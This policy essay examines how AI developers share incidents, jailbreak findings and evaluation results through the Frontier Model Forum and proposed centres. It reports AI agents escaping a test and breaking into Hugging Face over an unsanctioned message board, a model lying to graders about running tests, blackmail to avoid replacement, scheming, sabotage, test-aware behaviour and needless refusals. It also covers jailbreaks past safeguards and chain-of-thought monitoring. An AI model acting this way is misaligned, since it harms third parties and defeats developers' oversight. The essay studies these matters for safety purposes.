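Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's servers. Incident response means stopping the agent, revoking the passwords it stole and repairing the damage. The developer leads this work, often with outside help, and has to act before it fully understands what happened. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing would ideally have started before the escape, with developers telling each other that their agents were probing test environments for ways out.

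The brief recommends a narrow definition of a reportable incident, since too many minor reports could make the serious ones harder to notice. It also warns against deadlines that assume the developer already knows the cause. Under its proposal, developers would mostly report near misses and other early signs through voluntary channels.

This is sensible up to a point, but the Forum's members fund it and have an interest in narrow reporting duties. Near misses are often the most useful warnings. If only the voluntary channel covers them, outsiders can't tell whether companies are sharing them, because the Forum publishes too little about its exchange.

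### Cooperation against distillation

The clearest example of rivals using the exchange concerns a threat to their profits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

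A company copying other firms' models can spread its requests across many accounts and several developers, so each developer sees only part of the pattern. If the developers compare network addresses or the wording of suspicious requests, what one finds can help the others identify accounts they had missed.

Sharing evidence of distillation also makes commercial sense because it protects a developer's lead, whereas sharing a safety finding usually gives some of that lead away. Even a company that cared only about profit would take part. The cooperation therefore shows that close competitors can share sensitive information through the channel, but it is weak evidence of their willingness to make sacrifices for safety. It also stretches an agreement that permits only uses related to safety and security.

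The companies still seem unsure how much they may tell each other. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The difficulty probably lies in what companies do after sharing information. Sharing the technical signs of an attack resembles ordinary cybersecurity work, but agreeing to refuse a particular customer could look like a boycott. Export law is a separate problem, because telling a rival's foreign employee about controlled technology can count as an export.

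### Do companies share their own failures?

If companies cooperate most easily against a common adversary, they should be slowest to share information that makes them look careless. Some evidence fits this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic and OpenAI pay outside researchers to find jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from revealing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models therefore might not be allowed to warn the others.

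Other developers make it hard to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. The essay suggests that developers may stay silent partly because they fear liability, since a record of a known flaw can help someone sue. Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting channels, but their account of the programmes' terms is specific and easy to check.

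Some disclosures are evidence against this pattern. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past controls during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could hardly have concealed this, since another company was the victim. OpenAI and Anthropic's disclosures of the accidents in which graders saw models' private reasoning are better counterexamples, because outsiders would have struggled to discover those accidents.

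Companies admit failures, but mostly in public and in their own words, leaving out details such as the scale of training. There is little sign that they privately give rivals the details needed to repeat the investigation. But such exchanges could easily leave no public trace, which is another reason for the Forum to publish figures.

In June 2026, a dispute arose over a flaw that one Forum member found in another's model. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took the finding to the White House, and at least five other companies also called officials. A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down and did not explain the threat. The government then imposed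 export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone.

The Forum's agreement covers jailbreaks, but neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions the Forum in its account of the dispute. This doesn't establish that Amazon ignored the channel, since the government may have asked Amazon for feedback on the model, as IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* notes.

The companies also disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also reported that in the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Access returned on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often.

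Warnings are much less useful if the sender and recipient can't agree on what counts as severe. Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is for an attacker to find. The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. Companies can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the risk, but they can't lower it.

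The first criterion depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored highly if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner can find the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would also score at or near zero. But Anthropic drafted this scale during the dispute, so an independent body would be better placed to assign the scores. In November the Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws.

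### The model borrowed from cybersecurity

Companies in banking, power and other industries already exchange warnings through information-sharing centres, usually called ISACs. American banks set up theirs in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged industries to create them. A bank that receives a malicious email might send the centre the address of the attacker's server. The centre can remove the bank's name, mark how widely recipients may share the warning, and send it to the other members, which then block the address.

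Sharing warnings works well among banks partly because a warning is short and reveals nothing about the bank's products. A warning about a jailbreak is similar, but a useful warning about a training fault may require the developer to reveal how it trained its model.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption and also protects American companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing cyber-threat information. When a company shares information with the government, that information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the company keeps its trade-secret rights and legal privilege. In return, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

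The Act's future is uncertain. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. It lapsed briefly during that year's government shutdown, and attempts at a long renewal have repeatedly stalled (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. In November, industry groups were pressing Congress to keep the protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

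Information that companies share before the Act expires stays protected afterwards, but developers can't easily base a permanent exchange on a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

Even a permanent Act would protect only some of what AI developers need to share. If an agent broke into another company's servers, the technique it used would probably count as a sign of a cyber threat. Evidence of distillation is less certain to qualify, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. The Act might cover evidence of copying done with stolen passwords, but not of copying done through ordinary paid accounts in breach of their terms. A warning about the model that lied to its grader would almost certainly fall outside the Act, since nobody attacked a computer system. The developer would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, which probably allows the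 exchange, and would have no special protection if someone later used its warning as evidence in a lawsuit.

### Proposals for an AI centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber office. By February 2026, it had no launch date, and a senior official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). A separate body at the Kennedy Space Center had already taken the name (AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025).

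*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argued for using existing centres instead of creating a new one. Meserole also told Congress that building on trusted channels would be faster than creating new ones. That is probably true for urgent cyber threats, although Meserole runs one of those channels.

The government did create a different group in July 2026, after an executive order in June. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), it brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy companies, to share information about software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. It includes developers of open-source models, though the White House did not name them.

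The table compares these plans with two proposals from researchers. The last column is a judgment based on each plan's stated purpose.

| Plan | Who would take part | Who would run it | Would it cover a model deceiving its own developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC in the Action Plan | Not settled | Homeland Security and two other federal bodies would set it up | Unclear, as its subject is security threats |
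| AI-ISAC proposed by Banerjee and Aarne | Frontier developers and national security agencies | Homeland Security would set it up | Perhaps, if someone had tampered with the model |
| Existing industry centres | Their current members | The centres themselves | Probably not |
| Government group of July 2026 | AI developers and essential services | Federal agencies | No, as it deals with flaws in other software |
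| Clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Frontier developers, with reports from users and outside researchers | An independent organization | No, as it would handle jailbreaks |

The clearinghouse would copy CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has accepted reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. A researcher would report a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, give the developers a limited time to fix it, and then let the researcher publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Of the five plans, this one best addresses the weaknesses of the Forum's exchange, because it would reach companies outside the Forum and let the public see whether it worked.

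The main difficulty with such an exchange is getting developers to join, because they would give up control over how severe a flaw sounds and when the public learns of it. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for its own exchange. If every group of companies builds a separate channel, some developers could receive reports of the same jailbreak several times and others not at all.

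None of these plans clearly covers faults that arise in training without an attacker. Congress or the companies could fix this by adding a fourth category to the Forum's three, for a model's unexpected behaviour and its likely cause, and by extending the legal protections to it. The definition would need to be narrow enough to exclude product plans, but a report that a grader rewarded claims it could not verify would easily qualify.

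### What aviation has that AI lacks

The Forum's brief names aviation as an industry to learn from. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

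The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting confidential reports of hazards and mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that could identify the people or the airline, add reports to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

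AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work:

- **Anonymity.** Removing a name hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands. If a centre told six developers that one of them had found a particular fault, each of the other five could guess the source with at least a one in five chance of being right. Any detail about the model would improve the odds.
- **A trusted recipient that can't punish.** NASA understands flying but doesn't regulate airlines. The Forum depends on the companies for money, and the Fable dispute gave developers a reason to fear telling the government about a flaw.
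- **Reports from individuals.** A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. The Forum's agreement is between companies, so a researcher who notices a fault generally needs the employer's approval to share it.
- **Safety knowledge that is separate from the product.** Airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports and gain little from a rival's crash. Frontier developers compete on the training methods that cause some of their faults.
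- **Independent investigation.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline accidents and publishes the causes, so an airline that stays silent can't expect to keep them secret. AI developers mostly investigate themselves.

Airlines also share flight data, which is more sensitive than a pilot's report. Since 2007, they have pooled it through a programme in which MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data. An airline can compare its record with the industry's but can't look up a particular competitor's. AI developers could use a similar arrangement to compare how often their models deceive graders. With only six companies, though, each could subtract its own figures to learn the average of the other five, and a very unusual result would be easy to trace.

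Better anonymity may matter less for the simplest warnings. United could have told TWA that pilots were misreading the approach to Dulles without revealing anything about its business. A developer can share the cause of its grading fault in the same way. It mainly needs a recipient outside the company and an assurance that nobody will use the warning against it.

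## Why developers' safety evaluations are hard to compare and standardise

A developer that hears about a rival's grading fault will want to know whether its own model has the same fault, and how badly. The two companies can compare results only if they test their models in the same way, and mostly they don't. The reasons are partly technical, but developers also want to keep parts of their tests secret and avoid ranking last in a public comparison.

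### What a common test has to fix

A safety evaluation has at least six parts, and changing any of them can change the result:

- **The tasks** are the questions or simulated situations that testers give the model.
- **The model version** matters because a developer trains many versions before release and often updates the model afterwards.
- **Elicitation** is how hard the testers push the model, including how many attempts they allow.
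- **The safeguards** are the filters and monitoring around the model. Testers switch them off to see what a thief could get from the model, and leave them on to see what an ordinary customer could get.
- **The scoring** turns the model's answers into a number. The grader may be a person or another model.
- **The threshold** is the score at which the developer has to act, for example by delaying a release.

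Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt will report 10%. Another that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If both treat 50% as the threshold for danger, they will reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Differences in test setup can also change real scores substantially. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the test's organizer. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. Astra is therefore almost 9 points behind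 Fable when both use the standard setup, but 21 points ahead if its score with the adapted setup is used instead.

ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but a gap like this would matter a great deal on a test of dangerous abilities. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, while the adapted one gives a better idea of the worst a model could do, because attackers also adapt their tools. One protocol can't easily serve both purposes, so developers would probably have to run a standard version and separately report what else they tried.

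### Why developers guard each part

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published task can end up in the training data along with its answer. Suppose 20% of a test's tasks have leaked, and a model gets all of those right but only 40% of the rest. It scores 52%, which overstates its real ability by 12 points. If a test of refusals leaks, a model can look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse the exact questions in the test and little else. Keeping the tasks private prevents this, but then other companies can't run the test or judge whether the tasks are any good. Developers also have a security reason to keep biology tasks private, since an attacker could learn from a realistic question with a correct answer.

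Developers have a commercial reason not to let rivals test an unreleased model, because the rivals would learn what is coming. But if rivals test only released models, they will find some faults after customers already have the models.

Elicitation is probably the hardest part to share, because the same methods can improve a product. Astra's gap of almost 30 points suggests how valuable they can be. Developers also have an incentive to put little effort into elicitation, because one that tries hard to make its model show a dangerous ability will report a more alarming score than a rival that barely tried. A common rule about effort would remove this incentive, but to check that a rival had followed it, a developer would need to see the methods the rival is hiding.

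If a developer switches off its safeguards for a competitor's testers, it gives them a model that will help with some harmful requests, but if it leaves the safeguards on, the testers can work out what the filters look for.

Scoring rules and thresholds are easier to share but hard to agree on, because they affect whose models do well. A bank choosing between two models may not read the footnotes to their results, so a weak result can lose a developer sales even if a grading error caused it. If missing a threshold means delaying a release, each developer will prefer a threshold that its own next model can meet.

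### Graded disclosure for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's members have tried to settle who should see which parts of a biological evaluation. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts the information into three tiers. The last column of the table applies the tiers to a hypothetical test of whether a model can help someone fix a failed virology experiment.

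| Tier | Who may see it | What it covers | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, model, sample tasks, main results and limitations | The scores of the model and of human experts, and one question without the name of the virus |
| 2 | Trusted networks, including other developers, government agencies and some researchers | Full threat model, detailed methods and interpretation, elicitation | How an attacker might use the help, and which tools raised the model's score |
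| 3 | Those responsible for the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets | The full set of questions, and any prompt that defeated the model's refusals |

Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but too few agreed for the methods to be included in the first tier. The brief suggests that developers instead publish more general information, such as how many hours the testers spent or that they gave the model tools. Hours are a crude measure, but they would show whether the testers had made a serious effort.

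The tier that information belongs in can also depend on the test result. Some experts wanted more openness when a developer says that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If the model is dangerous, the developer may publish little more than a general risk level. This precaution makes sense, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. The brief partly makes up for this by allowing information about a weakness to be shared more widely after the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

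The tiers would help readers judge a result, but not repeat the test. To repeat it, another developer would need the elicitation methods from the second tier and often a private test set from the third. According to the brief, companies could sometimes share these test sets through the Frontier Model Forum. An earlier Forum brief classified biological evaluations by method and subject, so that developers could at least use the same names for the same kinds of test.

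The restrictions reflect commercial interests as well as danger. The brief cites "proprietary concerns" about training data and lists custom-made benchmarks among the methods too sensitive or proprietary to publish. A developer could therefore follow the tiers exactly and still withhold some information mainly because it is commercially valuable.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

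In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic took part because no single team can explore every useful idea for an evaluation.

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI (2025), its testers reached the Claude models through the public API, the programming interface ordinary customers use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests.

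The table combines OpenAI's results with those in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report.

| Test | Tester | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a secret password | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | A harder version separated the models slightly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models | Grading errors explained most of the gap |
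| Answering factual questions | OpenAI | The Claude models declined up to 70% of the time; o3 answered more often but made more errors | The models could not search the web |
| Scheming | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies' models | OpenAI had built most of the scenarios to defeat its own smaller models |
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models | Claude models did much of the scoring |
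| Blackmail to avoid replacement | Anthropic | Every model would try it in some scenarios | The scenarios were artificial and gave strong incentives |
| Subtle sabotage | Anthropic | The Claude models succeeded most often | They were better at such tasks in general |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | About 4% for o3 and under 1% for Sonnet 4 | The 4% came from extreme cases |

The jailbreak test shows how an automatic grader can distort a comparison. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions with roughly 20 variations of each, or about 1,200 prompts, and scored each model on the most harmful tenth. When staff read the answers, they found that the grader often failed a model for redirecting a request instead of refusing it. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide a wish to exclude families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused and passed, while Opus 4 failed for explaining how to screen tenants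 lawfully and treat every applicant equally. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models, so a customer who saw only the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which company's models were safer.

In another test, the models had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answers. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from an application's developer. With this layer, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the layer out of the comparison. This made the test more equal but less like how some of OpenAI's customers use its models.

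For the scheming test, OpenAI ran each of 13 tasks 100 times. One task gave the model an impossible programming job to see whether it would claim to have finished, a failure similar to that of the model that reported tests it had never run. OpenAI averaged the results across tasks, but it also counted how many tasks had low rates, because an average can hide a high rate in a single task. A model that schemes 65% of the time in one task and never in the others has the same 5% average as a model that schemes 5% of the time in all of them.

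The two companies' models also differed in their written reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so explicitly, whereas Opus 4 often seemed to avoid words related to deception while still deceiving. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore detect lies well in one model and badly in the other, even if both lied equally often.

Both companies acknowledged limits to the comparison. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. Its testers had also chosen many prompts because they worked against OpenAI's models, which tends to make a rival's models look better. Anthropic's tests used a text-based interface to the models that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Some also relied on writing the first words of a model's answer,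 which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do.

The exercise was only modestly useful for finding unknown faults. OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, but that Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing, were useful. OpenAI also wanted more standardised software for running evaluations, which would make future exercises easier. The commercial risk was fairly small because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published the results on 27 August. Still, two close competitors published unflattering findings about each other's products, and neither had to reveal how it trained its models.

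### Access to a rival's model

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude on 29 July (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*), about four weeks before the companies published their joint results. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using its service to build competing products or train competing models (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI replied that it used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

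Anthropic blocked OpenAI from accessing Claude models over an alleged contract breach but promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to their joint alignment tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

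Even with such an exception, safety testing can be hard to separate from competitive development. A developer that sees a rival's model refuse a harmful request more gracefully will want to improve its own model, and making it safer also makes it more competitive. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to stop rivals from copying Claude, but under its terms it also decides what counts as a safety test. An agreement that listed the permitted tests in advance would give a rival more security.

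In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported in September. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary, *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and dangers in each other's models. Each would get API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

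The companies abandoned the plan after reaching the contract stage, for reasons that are not public, and they do not appear to have repeated the 2025 exercise. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests that trade secrets, distillation and legal liability all discourage such deals. The reported terms dealt with much of the first two problems, since the companies would have tested only public models and kept no data. Liability is harder to address in a contract, because a rival's written warning would be a record that the developer knew of a fault. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, as saying that the liability "would be enormous" if a developer released a model despite such a warning. That liability would give developers a strong reason to act on warnings, but it would also discourage them from asking rivals to test their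 models.

Ehsan concludes that cross-testing can hardly remain voluntary, because a company that refuses avoids creating such a record. The 2025 exercise is some evidence against this, though it came before the accidents and lawsuits of 2026. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of staying out but raise costs for smaller developers. Two leading companies that certified each other could also make it harder for others to compete.

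### Why general research is easier to share

Researchers at competing companies do work together on questions about AI models in general. In July 2025, while the joint exercise was under way, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined outside researchers to publish *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They warned that the way developers train later models could make the models' written reasoning less useful to monitors. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can read this reasoning and to consider the effect on monitoring before changing how they train models.

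The paper gave competitors a common idea of what to protect without requiring any of them to reveal a training method. When OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed that graders had seen their models' reasoning, readers already knew why this mattered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* also lists a January 2026 brief on the subject.

On 3 December 2026, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that training on more varied tasks with the same total compute will favour strategies that work across many tasks, because a strategy that helps with only one kind of task gets reinforced less often as that task's share of training shrinks. One strategy that works across many tasks is reward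 seeking, in which a model tries to do whatever its grader will score well.

General findings like these are easier to share. They don't rank products, so companies can't use them to sell against each other, and they don't create a record that a particular company knew its product was dangerous. Researchers can often test them on old or small models. Researchers also want credit for their discoveries, and a company that lets them publish will find it easier to hire them.

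A developer could take Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction as a warning that adding more varied tasks may encourage reward-seeking. But an outsider couldn't tell whether this had happened in a particular model without knowing secret details of how the developer trained it.

### One standard or many tests

If developers did agree on a common test, they might also all miss the same faults. Suppose that each of five developers has a test with a 60% chance of catching a certain fault, and that the tests work independently. If every model goes through all five, the chance of catching the fault is

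$$1-(1-0.6)^5 \approx 99\%$$

With a single common test it stays at 60%, and a test that misses the fault in one company's model may well miss it in the others. In practice tests overlap, so the benefit of variety would be smaller, and it exists only if developers run one another's tests. If each company keeps its own test private, each model still faces only one test, and nobody can compare the results.

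Developers and models can also adapt to a familiar test. Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a result from the 2025 research on blackmail, in which Claude blackmailed someone 55% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test. If those rates stayed fixed, a model that took 20% of the scenarios for tests would blackmail in about 45% of them overall. If it took 80% for tests, the rate would fall to about 16%, though the model would be no safer. The real relationship may be less simple, since more realistic scenarios may also be more tempting. But a widely used public test would be easy for later models to recognise. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which found frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments, also warns that models may behave differently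 when they recognise a test.

One way to reduce these problems is to standardise what a test measures but keep changing the tasks. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic that does something like this. A researcher describes a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often the behaviour appears and how severe it is. The team published results for four behaviours across 16 models. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with the team's judgments, and it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones the team had deliberately made misbehave. Rival developers can run it without sharing secrets, but they still need access to one another's models and can't switch off the safeguards around them without help.

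A common standard for reporting would be easier still. Each developer could use its own tests but state the model version, the number of attempts and tokens, which safeguards were on and how often people checked the grader. Readers would then know when two scores are not comparable, and developers would reveal little about their methods. The most serious dangers would still need a shared test, because customers and other developers need to compare models directly on those.

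Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may attempt some of this through the standards body they are planning. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the financial journalist 李, describes plans for the body to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors.

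In September, the planners had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the government's testing centre. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first evaluations, though the body could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that leaving them out would let the three founding companies write rules that their competitors have to follow. Letting those competitors help choose the tests would reduce that risk, and the tests they suggest might catch faults that the founders missed.

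## Outside evaluators who see confidential information

A developer won't show a competitor how it trains its models, but it might show an outside evaluator that doesn't build any. The evaluator can then examine confidential information and publish its conclusions. When OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen its models' reasoning, Redwood Research's reviewer had to guess the scale of the training. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could have looked up the figure, worked out how much of the training had gone wrong, and told readers whether it was enough to matter, without revealing the figure.

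Apollo Research argues that outsiders who review training runs can make a developer's claims more credible without disclosing anything sensitive. The most extensive version of this is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

### Requirements that conflict

An evaluator needs access to the relevant evidence, the expertise to interpret it, independence from the developer, freedom to publish, and enough security to protect the evidence from theft. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) takes independence to mean that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

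It is hard for an outside evaluator to combine expertise, independence, access to confidential information, freedom to publish and good security. Many people who know enough to investigate frontier training learned it at a frontier developer, and may still have friends there or own shares in the company. The more an evaluator sees, the more the developer will want to cut from the evaluator's report. Working for several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but it puts several companies' secrets in one place.

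Access is also of limited use without good methods. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

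Developers have often given outside testers a nearly finished model for a short time before release. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read its reasoning. Even so, most of METR's evidence about the model's ability to do AI research came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

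More time would not stop models from recognising tests, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. A good result from a model that recognises tests tells the evaluator very little. Suppose an evaluator begins with a 10% suspicion that a model is secretly working against its developer. A harmless model always passes the test, while a scheming one usually spots it and passes 80% of the time. After a pass, the suspicion is still

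$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9}\approx 8.2\%$$

Suppose the evaluator can also read the training records, and that scheming would leave a trace in them 70% of the time. If the evaluator finds no trace, the 0.8 in the formula becomes 0.8 × 0.3, and the estimated probability that the model is scheming falls to about 2.6%. These figures are invented, and real records would produce false alarms, but a second kind of evidence helps most when the model can't easily fake it.

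Training records can also explain a fault. At the developer whose new grader taught its model to lie about running tests, an outside evaluator with the training records could see that the grader had rewarded the lies. Examining only the finished model might reveal a few lies, or none, depending on how the model behaved during the evaluation.

Some of the danger arises before release, when a developer's own staff are already using a model. For this reason, METR was arguing by January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was an inadequate framework, according to its *Updates*. A company may use a model it never releases to build the next one.

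Apollo concedes that outsiders will rarely understand a training run as well as the people who ran it. But it argues that looking for scheming requires different skills from building models, and that one evaluator can develop those skills by working with many developers. This depends on reviews of training runs becoming normal, since a single cooperative developer would not provide enough experience. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it. Its members have an interest in that view, but it is probably right.

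### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and the case shows what inside access can add. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

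About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated wrote to one another on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

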